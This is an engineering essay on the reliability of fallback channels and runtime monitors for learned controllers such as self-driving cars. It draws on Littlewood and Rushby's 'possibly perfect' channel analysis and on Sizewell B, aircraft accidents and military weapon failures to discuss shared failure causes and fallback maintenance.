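Littlewood and Rushby consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complicated and can be expected to fail occasionally, with probability p_A on a randomly chosen demand. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no critical design fault. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it would never fail critically, however long it was in use. Let p_B be the probability that channel B is not perfect.

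On any demand there are four possibilities:

1. A works and B is perfect. The system is safe.
2. A works and B is imperfect. The system is still safe, because A is enough.
3. A fails and B is perfect. B makes the system safe.
4. A fails and B is imperfect. The system may fail.

Only the last case is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby make the harshest possible assumption about it, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

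P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

This multiplication avoids the error in the braking example because the second number is the chance that B is imperfect. In the braking example, both numbers were chances of failing on a particular demand, and a hard demand raised both at once. Whether B is perfect was settled when its builders finished it and doesn't change from one demand to the next. We may infer from A's failure that the demand is hard, but that failure doesn't make a perfect B imperfect.

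Hard demands could still make an imperfect B more likely to fail, but they cannot make the result any worse, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains a close variant of the argument with two urns. One urn holds a ball for every demand the system might meet, and the black balls are the demands on which A fails. The other holds a ball for every program that B's builders might have written, and the black balls are the bad programs. One ball is drawn from each urn. The draws are independent, so the chance that both balls are black is the product of the two separate chances. With two ordinary programs, only one draw matters because both programs face the same demand, so their chances of failure can't simply be multiplied.

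In the braking example, a fallback with a 1% chance of being imperfect would cut the joint failure rate from 0.0001 to at most 0.000011, about nine times lower. This limit rests on the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect fallback never helps, whereas the ordinary fallback worked nine times out of ten even on hard demands.

A 1% chance of imperfection is a demanding standard, however. In the 1986 experiment, 21 of the 27 programs failed at least once in a million tests, so at least 78% were imperfect. In the 2026 repetition by Ron and colleagues, at least 44% of the programs were imperfect. Ordinary programming, whether by students or by AI, falls far short of the standard, even for programs only a few hundred lines long.

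### The Sizewell B reactor

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of one author's part in assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor has two systems that can each shut it down alone.

The primary protection system runs on software that also tests its own hardware and manages its own spare parts. These extra jobs brought it to about 100,000 lines of code. The system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, because nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults.

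The secondary system does much less and needs no software, because its logic is in the wiring. Its parts can still break, but engineers understand that kind of failure better. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the design was simple enough to claim it had no faults, though a regulator would reasonably have wanted a probability for that claim.

If the regulator had accepted a 1% chance of a design fault in the wiring, the bound would be one failure in 100,000 demands. A reactor might need an emergency shutdown about twice a year, so the bound is equivalent to one failure in 50,000 years. The calculation leaves out unnecessary shutdowns, which either system can cause.

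Sizewell B pairs a complicated primary system, shown to be reliable by testing, with a simple fallback, shown to be reliable by analysis. A designer would want the same structure for a learned controller. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure would give 95% confidence that the primary's failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. If the manufacturer retrains the controller's network, it has to repeat those tests, but the analysis of the fallback remains valid.

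### What has to be perfect in a Simplex system

At Sizewell B, both systems monitor the reactor continuously, but the fallback controller in a Simplex design acts only if the monitor detects the danger and the switch works. The possibly perfect channel therefore has to include the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller. If each has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that the channel is imperfect could be as high as 3%.

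This rules out many of the monitors described in the previous section. The runway monitor with a 5% miss rate is known to be imperfect, so its p_B is 1 and the bound on the system's failure rate is just the network's own failure rate. Such a monitor can still be very useful, but its designer again has to work with ordinary failure rates and an unknown covariance. A simple state monitor with a proven recoverable region is more plausibly perfect.

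The proof has to apply to the real machine. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish a perfect channel from one that has a valid proof of correctness, because a valid proof can still rest on a wrong description of the world. The delivery robot that ended up 11 metres from its path had a proof, but that proof did not account for wheel slip.

### How to put a number on perfection

Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could credibly put the chance of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for a simple channel that has been extensively analyzed and tested. They admit that nobody has experience making such estimates. Each estimate is a degree of belief, and two competent assessors could disagree by a factor of ten.

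An assessor cannot tell from a million successful tests whether a channel is perfect or has a fault that shows up once in a billion demands. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests would not raise an assessor's confidence that a channel is perfect.

They propose asking for slightly less. A "quasi-perfect" channel may have faults, but it fails so rarely, with probability at most ε, that nobody would expect to see it happen. The bound becomes

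P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the chance that the channel is not even quasi-perfect. This is easier to support with tests, but ε has to be very small. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, an ε of one in 10,000 gives 99% confidence of never seeing a failure. With the earlier values of p_A and p_B, however, the bound rises to about 11 failures in 100,000 demands, against one in 100,000 for a channel that may be truly perfect. To get close to the original figure, ε would have to be about one in a million.

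### When an assessor's doubts are linked

The product p_A × p_B is exact only if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and the same doubt may affect both estimates.

Suppose an assessor isn't sure whether the company that built both channels is competent, and thinks the two cases equally likely. If the company is competent, A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If it isn't, A fails on 19 demands in 10,000 and B has a 1.9% chance of being imperfect. The correct method is to multiply the two figures within each case and then average the results, which gives a bound of 1.8 failures in 100,000 demands. That is nearly double the one in 100,000 from multiplying the averages for A (one in 1,000) and B (1%), although the channels are the same in both calculations.

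Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for any fault that could affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system should do. They assume that if there is such a fault, the system is certain to fail. The bound is then

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the case without such a fault. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends never claiming a common-cause probability below one in 100,000, and Littlewood and Rushby use that value for C. With P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the bound is about two failures in 100,000 demands.

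Half of that comes from C. If the designer improved both channels until each number was one in 10,000, the product would become a thousand times smaller, but the bound would only fall from two in 100,000 to about one in 100,000. Further work on either channel alone would then barely lower the bound.

Littlewood and Povyakalo sum up another way to handle the doubts as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor might be 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million, however the doubts are linked. But the method doesn't limit how often the system could fail in the remaining 15%, which may be the part that matters most for a reactor.

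### When the specification is wrong

Building a fallback carefully doesn't help if its designers specified the wrong behavior. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its four engines stopped. The tanks feeding those engines were empty and the tanks for the other two were very low, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

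Two computers managed the fuel, and the system put the one it judged healthier in charge. Both had known faults. The one in charge could still work out the right pump commands but could not send them, and the rule for judging health did not take this into account.

The aircraft also had a separate, simpler device that measured the fuel and gave a warning when it ran low. The warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. One fuel computer still counted as working under the faulty definition of health, so the device's warning never reached the crew.

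## What the primary and the fallback may share

On the A340, one faulty test of health affected both the fuel system and the warning that should have backed it up. Littlewood and Rushby account for links of this kind with a separate term. When a monitor watches a primary that runs all the time, they put the rate of dangerous failures at no more than

M + F × P

where M is the rate of failures that come from anything the two sides share, F is the primary's rate of dangerous failures from all other causes, and P is the chance that the monitor is imperfect.

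Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives a limit of one failure in a million hours. If the network and the monitor also rely on the same laser scanner, and it gives both a misleading reading once in 100,000 hours, the limit rises to 11 failures in a million hours, ten of them from the scanner.

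### Sensors and perception

A verified braking controller cannot protect a car from obstacles the network misses if the network is its only source of information about obstacles. If the network misses a parked lorry, the monitor receives a report of an empty road, correctly calculates from that report that the car has room to stop, and leaves the network in control. The fallback never brakes, even though it and the monitor are both working correctly.

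Soldiers have the same weakness. A rifle and a pistol have separate sights, but the soldier looks for the enemy with one pair of eyes, so neither weapon helps against an enemy the soldier hasn't seen.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, it changed its classification of a pedestrian and so ignored the person. These errors did not necessarily cause each crash, but a fallback that relied on the same perception could not have helped in any of them.

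The fallback needs to interpret the scene separately from the primary. Using different physical sensors is also desirable, but it matters less because a scanner is much less likely to fail than a network is to misread a scene. The software that cleans up the sensor readings falls between the two and is easy to overlook.

Qantas flight 72 shows how the processing of sensor readings can fail. In October 2008 the Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down off Western Australia without any command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units was sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control software was supposed to ignore such spikes, but it let some through when they came a particular interval apart. Littlewood and Rushby attribute this to a poor spike-rejection algorithm, and note that the software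 had no backup of a different design. Having three air data units therefore did not protect the aircraft once that software accepted a wrong value.

### A detector that engineers can analyse

Bansal and colleagues gave the monitor its own way of finding obstacles. It uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflections, and an algorithm that uses no machine learning. The scanner's beams are stacked vertically, and the algorithm compares each reflection with the one below it. On a flat road, neighbouring points lie at about the same height. Where a beam hits a car or a wall, the line from one point to the next turns sharply upwards, and the algorithm treats a turn of more than 10 degrees as an obstacle.

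This is possible because the monitor's job is much smaller than the network's. It needs only the distance to each obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross, so it does not have to tell a lorry from a tree. Small errors that make an obstacle seem closer than it is are acceptable, since they only make the car slow down too early. The design must strictly limit errors that make an obstacle seem farther away.

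Geometry also lets the engineers calculate what the detector can miss. At distance x, it is certain to find any obstacle whose height is at least

ax + b

where a and b depend on the scanner and its position on the car. Nobody can write such a formula for a large neural network. For the scanner on the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, the smallest obstacle certain to be found was less than half a metre tall at every distance up to 75 metres.

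The team checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo's cars had recorded. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye. They concluded that 153 had inaccurate labels and that the detector had split each of the other ten in two, which left no real misses.

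The 7,565 cases are not independent, because the scanner recorded many of the same obstacles repeatedly as the car moved. If they were independent, we could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below about one in 2,500, but the evidence is much weaker than that. The detector's makers also judged the doubtful cases themselves.

In a second test, the simulated car's scanner had a range of 100 metres, but the team could guarantee a stop only below 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h). At that speed, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, and the scanner is certain to detect an obstacle 0.75 metres tall only within roughly that distance.

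The researchers then deleted the obstacle from the network's output and started the car at various speeds and distances. Below the limit, the results matched those of a car that braked from the start of each run, which is the best any braking fallback can do. Above the limit, the car crashed more often than in that ideal case.

Fog is a harder problem. The team's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the range would be 10 metres, which would lower the simulated car's speed limit to about 12 metres per second. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre. The scanner's lowest beam meets the road 3.9 metres away, so the scanner would detect no points on the road, and the algorithm needs at least one to start from. The detector would therefore stop working in weather that also blinds the network's cameras.

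### Making the network supply the evidence

A monitor should be simple enough to verify, step in only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot do all three.

The main example is snow, which reflects laser beams, so a monitor that treats every nearby reflection as an obstacle will stop the car whenever it snows. A monitor that ignores nearby reflections until they make up a tenth of the total can miss a motorcycle, which may produce a smaller share. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it may be too complicated to verify.

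Their solution is to make the main controller show that the road is clear. The controller can use any software, including a neural network, to pick out LiDAR readings that support its command. The scanner signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave some out but cannot invent or alter any. The monitor then checks three things:

1. Every selected point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
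2. The points reach all four edges of the space the car is about to drive through.
3. No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a fixed size.

A reflection from far away is physical evidence that the beam met nothing on the way. If such reflections cover the lane closely enough, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out its reflections, this creates a gap, and the monitor rejects the command.

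The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the evidence when there was only confetti ahead, and rejected it when the researchers made the controller filter out the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the team proved those 32 lines correct by hand. This is good evidence that such a monitor can be tiny, but a few staged scenes are not enough to estimate how often it would miss something or stop needlessly in traffic.

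The design also has limits that testing would not remove. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same gap, so the car brakes for both. A tall but very thin pole can fit between the points. Some learned drivers turn camera images directly into steering commands, with no step where they could assemble evidence.

What I find most useful here for a designer is the direction of the errors.

 

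If the network selects the wrong readings, the car may stop on a clear road, but the monitor will not accept a blocked road as long as the scanner is working. The two sides share much of their information, but the network's mistakes can only make the system too cautious.

### Letting the monitor use the network's lane lines

The detector that Bansal and colleagues use has no information about lanes, so it can stop a car for an obstacle safely off to one side. *Synergistic Simplex* reduces these needless stops by giving the monitor the network's estimate of the lane lines. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

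The test used a simulated car whose learned driver failed to react to a stationary obstacle. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in the next lane:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a monitor that has no lane lines | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
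| With a monitor that has lane lines | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A car that completes only one in ten routes with a harmless obstacle would be unusable, and each needless stop on a motorway is dangerous. This is the best argument for some cooperation between the primary and the fallback.

Information can also flow the other way. The monitor can send the missed obstacle's location to the learned driver's planner, which can then propose a new path. This is much less risky, because the monitor also checks the new path and the fallback still brakes if it is unsafe. In a separate simulation, the car finished 29 of 39 routes this way when the obstacle was in its lane.

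Passing the network's output to the monitor needs more care. *Synergistic Simplex* bars the monitor from using anything that feeds the network's obstacle detection, because one fault there could then mislead both the network and the monitor. It allows the monitor to use detected lane lines, on the grounds that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds the other.

That condition is weaker than it sounds. In the simulated car, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data, so low sun might spoil both at once. Suppose it does. Let a be the chance that the lane mistake causes a crash by itself, b the chance that the missed obstacle does when nothing intervenes, and c the chance that the lane mistake misleads the monitor. The chance of a crash is a if the monitor ignores lane lines, and

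a + bc − abc

if it uses them. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance rises from 20% to 56%, though it would be 92% with no monitor at all. The paper calls the extra risk marginal. Whether it is depends on how often the two mistakes come together, and the tests could not show that because they assumed correct lane lines throughout.

### What the simulated car shares

The same car is a convenient example of a learned driver running beside a rule-based layer, because its designers document most of the links:

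| Shared item | What happens if it is wrong | What the design relies on |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Both sides may miss the same obstacle | An assumption that every sensor works |
| Speed reading | The monitor may misjudge the stopping distance | The same assumption |
| Lane lines | The monitor may dismiss an obstacle in the car's path | An assumption that lane detection is correct |
| Brakes | Neither side can stop the car | An assumption that the brakes work |

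The primary and the fallback use separate obstacle detectors, which is the most important separation. But the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the car is simulated, so it has no wiring or battery for the two to share.

Buyers of the Mercedes CLA would need a similar list for its learned driver and classical safety stack. Kani's description of the car's redundancy leaves unclear whether the two stacks share a scanner, a computer or a power supply.

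### The model of the machine

The fallback's recoverable region is calculated for a machine in a particular condition. Physical damage can make that calculation wrong, as the wet road did in the earlier braking example. The same damage may also be why the network failed, since the network learned to control an undamaged machine.

A soldier's decision to draw the pistol assumes that drawing takes about a second. With a wounded arm it may take three, and the same wound may be why the soldier could not clear the rifle.

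The primary and the fallback cannot be completely separated here, because both control the same machine. The designer can instead measure whether the machine still behaves as expected. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a second monitor that compares how the machine moves with how its model predicts it will move. If the difference grows too large, control passes to a fallback that estimates the disturbance and adjusts its commands to cancel it.

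In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitch, with damage introduced at different moments, the new monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, because it filters out rapid changes. The ordinary check on the recoverable region would still have detected it, but later.

The method works only for damage up to a size the designer specified in advance, and it assumes the sensors and actuators are intact. An aircraft that has lost part of its tail might meet neither condition.

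### The specification

The primary and the fallback should not follow the same detailed requirements, because a mistake in them would affect both. Littlewood and Rushby suggest taking the monitor's rules directly from the safety argument for the whole system. On the A340, a monitor could have checked whether the fuel was sensibly distributed among the tanks. This check would probably have raised the alarm much earlier than one that waited for the engines' own tanks to run low.

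Separate requirements can still be wrong. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft really did roll that fast during the recovery, so the monitor triggered a reset as specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while.

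The primary and the fallback also share whatever definition of safety somebody has chosen. If a regulator requires cars to detect only obstacles taller than 0.75 metres, neither a perfect monitor nor a perfect fallback has to stop for a small dog. Similarly, a soldier ordered to fire at the wrong house will do so with either weapon. Even with separate requirements, which are essential, the primary and the fallback cannot have separate definitions of safety, so people outside the design team need to review the one they share.

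### Computers and power

The first Ariane 5 rocket, on flight 501 in June 1996, had two identical inertial reference units to measure its movement. Both ran software from the Ariane 4, which accelerated more slowly. Less than a minute after lift-off, a number became too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit did the same a fraction of a second later, and the rocket swerved and broke up.

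The second unit would have helped if a chip had broken in the first, but it could not help when a number was too large for both. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain the flight would have succeeded if the software had ignored the error. Still, shutting down a faulty unit makes sense only if something else can take over, and here the only alternative had the same fault.

A learned controller and its fallback need separate software and, preferably, separate hardware. The two virtual machines on Nesti and colleagues' rover ran on one chip, so a cracked chip or a dead battery would have stopped both the network and the monitor. That was probably an acceptable risk for their rover, but it would not be for an aircraft.

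Sometimes the designer can make a loss of power trigger the fallback. On many lorries, air pressure holds off the spring brakes, so the brakes come on if the pressure is lost. Firearms avoid sharing a power source because every cartridge carries its own propellant. A rifle cannot drain the pistol's supply, although one missed delivery can leave a soldier short of ammunition for both.

### Actuators

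The two controllers usually have to share the brakes, the motors or the control surfaces, much as a soldier uses the same hands for both weapons. A pistol offers some protection because a soldier with one injured hand may still be able to fire it.

Cars have a similar partial remedy in their hydraulic brakes, which normally have two circuits so that one leak does not disable all four wheels. A designer can also give the fallback a separate electric brake, though both brakes still act through the same tyres on the same road. Complete separation is impossible, but it is still desirable to duplicate the parts most likely to fail.

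Sharing brakes is less worrying than sharing perception, because engineers have long experience of how brakes fail and can inspect them. A network's mistakes also do not usually damage the brakes, although a network that brakes too often could overheat them just before the fallback has to use them.

### Developers and tools

The Space Shuttle carried the best-known example of a backup program written by a separate team. Four of its computers ran the same primary software, written mostly by IBM, and if one computer broke, the others could outvote it. A fifth computer of the same type ran a simpler program from another contractor, Rockwell, in case a fault in the primary software disabled all four. The crew could switch to it by pressing a button.

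The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and no crew ever had to use the backup software in flight. That record is strong evidence that the primary software was good, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the backup would have worked. The two programs also had much in common, including the type of computer they ran on, the programming language and the vehicle's sensors.

The Shuttle's backup software had to stay in step with the primary software so that it could follow the data and be ready to take over. This link gave the system a new way to fail. In April 1981, a timing error in the primary software, which had about a one in 67 chance of appearing at start-up, left the two out of step, and NASA postponed the Shuttle's first launch by two days.

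It is desirable to have separate teams write the two controllers, but the experiments with student and AI programmers give little reason to rely on that alone. Using separate tools can matter as much. If one compiler translates both controllers into machine code, a fault in the compiler can corrupt both, no matter how different their designs are. Similarly, if a soldier cleans both weapons with the same kit, a problem with the kit can affect both.

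### Dust, fog and heat

On 13 July 2008, insurgents attacked a small American and Afghan outpost at Wanat in Afghanistan and killed nine American soldiers. Early in the fight they destroyed a missile launcher and kept soldiers away from the mortars. Soldiers then had to fire their M4 carbines as fast as they could, almost like machine guns. One staff sergeant used three M4s until each stopped working, then picked up a light machine gun that would not fire either. Another soldier later fixed that gun by changing its barrel.

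People still disagree about the cause. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the army's official history attributed the failures to sustained rapid fire rather than the carbine's design. A former army historian who had chronicled the battle told the newspaper that superiors had altered the account to absolve the weapons and senior officers. Some weapons failed fairly early in the fight, which overheating explains less well.

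Whether heat or a design fault caused the failures, another M4 would be a poor backup. Heat would have put every carbine in heavy use at risk, and a design fault would have been common to them all. A pistol still in its holster would have been cool and of a different design, but dust can get into both weapons.

One failure can also lead to the next. At Wanat, losing the heavy weapons put more strain on the carbines, which made them more likely to jam. Something similar could happen to a fleet of robotaxis whose fallback is to stop and call a remote operator. If a storm stops a hundred cars at once, a team that normally helps two at a time will leave most of them waiting in the road.

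The primary and fallback controllers face the same weather, so they should ideally have sensors that fail in different conditions. Radar, for example, works much better in fog than LiDAR does. Where no such sensor is good enough, the remaining option is to keep the machine out of conditions in which both controllers would fail.

### An attacker who chooses the conditions

The attackers at Wanat got so close that the outpost's automatic grenade launchers and the artillery supporting it could not safely or effectively hit many of their positions. The two weapons were very different, and a random fault would rarely have disabled both, but the attackers' closeness made both much less useful at the same time.

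The calculations in the previous section assume that demands arrive at random. In the example of two braking programs, each failed on 10% of the hard demands, so both failed on one hard demand in 100. An attacker with copies of the programs could test hard demands on a computer and would need about 100 tries, on average, to find one that defeated both. The attacker could then recreate that demand on the road as often as they liked. The joint failure rate of one in 10,000 would not apply, because both programs would fail on the chosen demand every time.

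A possibly perfect channel resists attack better. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of an imperfect fallback, an attacker who can always make the primary fail raises the limit from one failure in 100,000 demands to one in 100. But that 1% is the chance that the fallback has any flaw to find. Without a flaw, no number of attempts will succeed, but if there is one, a patient attacker may find it and use it against every car with the same software.

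Separate perception helps against some attacks. *Synergistic Simplex* cites work in which changing a single pixel altered a network's output. That change would not affect a LiDAR detector.

An attack on the LiDAR itself is more serious because it can mislead both the primary and the fallback. Bansal and colleagues exclude false laser signals from their guarantee, and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can also break it. The signatures that Jackson and colleagues use would stop malicious software from forging readings, but they would not help if someone fooled the scanner, because it would sign the false readings.

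Separation is never complete against an attacker, who can study both sides and look for whatever they still share. But taking over the network must not also give the attacker control of the monitor, the switch or the fallback.

### Deciding what to separate

A designer can list the ways the primary could become dangerous and check whether each cause could also disable the monitor, the switch or the fallback. For a learned driver, the obvious cause is misreading a scene, so the monitor needs another way to find obstacles. For the same reason, the monitor should not use lane lines from the driver's network until someone has measured how often that network gets lanes and obstacles wrong together.

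The parts that the primary and the fallback share must together be about as reliable as the whole system is meant to be, because they have no backup. If the target is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the shared brakes, scanner and power supply must together fail dangerously less often than that. Engineers can support such a figure for brakes with inspections, duplicate circuits and long service records. They have no comparable evidence for a large neural network, so the primary and the fallback should not share one.

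The rule is therefore to separate whatever can cause the primary's dangerous failures, and to justify everything still shared with evidence of its own.

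## Upkeep of a fallback and the harm it can do

A fallback can break even if it is separate from the primary. People soon notice a broken primary because they use it every day, but a broken fallback can go unnoticed for months until someone needs it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for large aircraft from the American aviation regulator, calls such faults latent failures because they are "not detected or annunciated when they occur".

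The earlier regulations allowed manufacturers to certify an aircraft in which a hidden fault plus one further failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such combinations. Inspections for serious hidden faults used to be only industry practice, but the rule now requires them where necessary. A car with a broken fallback has the same weakness, since it drives normally until the network makes a dangerous mistake.

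### How often to test

Suppose a fallback develops hidden faults at a constant rate λ, and a mechanic tests it at intervals of T and repairs any fault at once. The chance that it is broken is zero just after a test and rises steadily to about λT just before the next one. The average is half of that:

average unavailability ≈ λT/2

If the fault rate is 1% a month and the mechanic tests once a year, the fallback is broken about 6% of the time. With monthly tests, this falls to 0.5%. A Simplex system is protected only when its monitor, switch and fallback controller all work. If each develops faults at this rate, then with monthly tests the system is unprotected about 1.5% of the time.

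This calculation assumes that tests are instant and harmless and find every fault. Golay's (2005) nuclear engineering lecture, *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, removes those assumptions one at a time. A component that develops one fault in 10,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours is unavailable 5% of the time. If each test puts it out of service for 25 hours and 1% of tests lead to a 60-hour repair, its unavailability rises to 7%. Adding a 2% chance of a fault that the tests cannot find raises it to 8.7%.

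Testing more often is therefore not always better. If each test costs an average of d hours out of service, including repairs, the best interval is

T = √(2d/λ)

In Golay's example, the best interval between tests is about 716 hours, or 30 days. A car's computer might be able to test its fallback in a minute. At the same fault rate, the best interval would then be about 18 hours, so a test at the start of each day would be about right.

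Tests can also cause faults. Golay lists wear, damage during inspection, and failure to return the component to service correctly, and considers human error typically the most important problem. For example, a mechanic might disconnect the fallback for a test and forget to reconnect it, causing the kind of fault the test was meant to find.

### Exercising a fallback controller safely

A soldier can test a pistol fully by firing it at a range. Testing a car's fallback controller as fully would mean letting the network make a dangerous mistake at full speed, so engineers have to test the controller in pieces.

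The backup controller's software can run without controlling the machine. In a pendulum experiment in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), the monitor simulated each command from the network, followed by up to 100 steps under the backup controller, before it let the command through. When a backup runs in simulation at every step, a crash or a missing file cannot go unnoticed for months. But the simulation does not exercise the motors and would not reveal errors in the model of the machine.

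For a car, an engineer could test the monitor and the switch by feeding in a recording of an obstacle while the car is parked, then checking that the switch cuts off the network and applies the brakes. The fallback could also make the last stop of each trip instead of the network, at low speed and with nothing nearby. This would exercise the real brakes every day.

Brakes that hold a car during a depot test may still overheat when stopping it from 100 km/h, and no daily test can safely include an emergency stop in traffic. A manufacturer could test emergency stops on a closed track with a few cars from the fleet, and study the records of every real takeover.

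### Practice

A person who serves as the fallback, or operates it, also needs upkeep. In the CNA survey, 71% of soldiers who used the M9 pistol were satisfied with their training on it, compared with 85% for the M4 carbine, 82% for the M16 rifle and 77% for the M249 machine gun. Chance could explain the gap between the pistol and the machine gun, but not the gap between the pistol and the carbine.

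These figures measure soldiers' satisfaction with their training rather than their skill. Soldiers also gave the M9 the lowest ratings for accuracy, range and the weapon overall, so some of them may have marked down the training because they disliked the pistol. Another of Russell's results is better evidence that practice matters. Across the four weapons, soldiers with higher shooting qualifications had just as many stoppages as others but cleared them faster on average, so training seems to have helped them recover from stoppages.

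The loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, is a much more serious example of a fallback that had not been practiced. According to the French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from their usual mode, normal law, to a reduced one called alternate law. The two copilots had to fly by hand.

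One of them made inputs that destabilized the aircraft, and it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never diagnosed the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

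The Independent reported that neither copilot had recent training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with faulty speed readings. The investigators recommended making the high-altitude training mandatory. According to FlightGlobal, they attributed the excessive inputs to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, made worse by the lack of training. Pilots also learn that the aircraft cannot stall in normal law, and Code7700, a website for pilots, suggests that the crew may still have believed this after the mode had changed.

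Alternate law worked as its designers intended. The weak part of the fallback was the crew, who had to take over suddenly, without reliable speed readings, at an altitude where the aircraft needs delicate handling. A driver who has to take over from a learned controller could be in a similar position. As the network improves, the driver practises less and is left with only the situations the network can't handle. If a manufacturer relies on the driver as the fallback, someone has to make sure the driver gets regular practice at driving.

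### Software goes out of date

A fallback controller does not lose skill, so a program that could stop a car three years ago will give the same commands today, but the car may no longer respond in the same way. The Ariane 5 failure happened this way because the rocket reused software that had worked on the Ariane 4, which accelerated more slowly.

The vehicle can change, for instance when its brakes wear or its owner adds a heavy roof rack, and so can its surroundings. The car in the earlier example needed 37.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second on a flat, dry road, but it needs about 40.3 metres on a 5% downhill slope. A company that moves its cars from a flat city to a hilly one therefore has to recalculate the recoverable region, even though the program has not changed.

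Updating the network can also make the fallback out of date. For example, the narrow side margins on Nesti and colleagues' rover might no longer be safe if a later network had a higher speed limit. A daily self-test would miss all of these problems, because nothing in the vehicle is broken. The designer should therefore list everything the fallback's proof assumes about the vehicle, the network and the roads, and check the list whenever one of them changes.

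### The M18 pistol

A fallback can also hurt people when nobody needs it. In July 2025, Brayden Lovan, a 21-year-old airman, died at a base in Wyoming from a shot from an M18, the US Air Force's service pistol. According to unconfirmed early reports, the pistol went off in its holster after Lovan had put it on a table.

The command in charge of the base stopped using the pistol the following day and inspected all 7,970 that it owned, according to TWZ's *Sig M18 Pistol Returned To Service By Air Force Global Strike Command* (2025). Inspectors found problems with 191 of them, mostly worn parts, but the command attributed none of its recorded discharges to a malfunction. On 25 August, it resumed using the pistols that had passed inspection.

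The account of the holster turned out to be false. Slayton (2026), in *Final Air Force review finds M18 pistols ‘safe, reliable’*, reports that two airmen admitted at their courts-martial to making false statements about the shooting. They testified that the shot came after someone had aimed a pistol at Lovan.

The Air Force had meanwhile ordered a wider inspection. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases final results of M18 MHS supplemental inspection* (2026) gives the results from the final report of 23 January 2026. Inspectors examined 96% of the pistols in use, 113,479 in all, and found no condition in any of them that could have made it fire without a command.

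Separate lawsuits allege that the P320, the civilian pistol on which the M18 is based, has fired without anyone pulling the trigger. An FBI report on a Michigan police officer's version of the M18 identified several possible faults and called for more study of the design. Sig Sauer, the manufacturer, rejects those conclusions and says the FBI could not reproduce its findings under a test procedure both sides had agreed on. The Air Force's inspection does not settle the dispute, because it looked for worn or damaged parts, which is a poor way to find a fault that every pistol would share.

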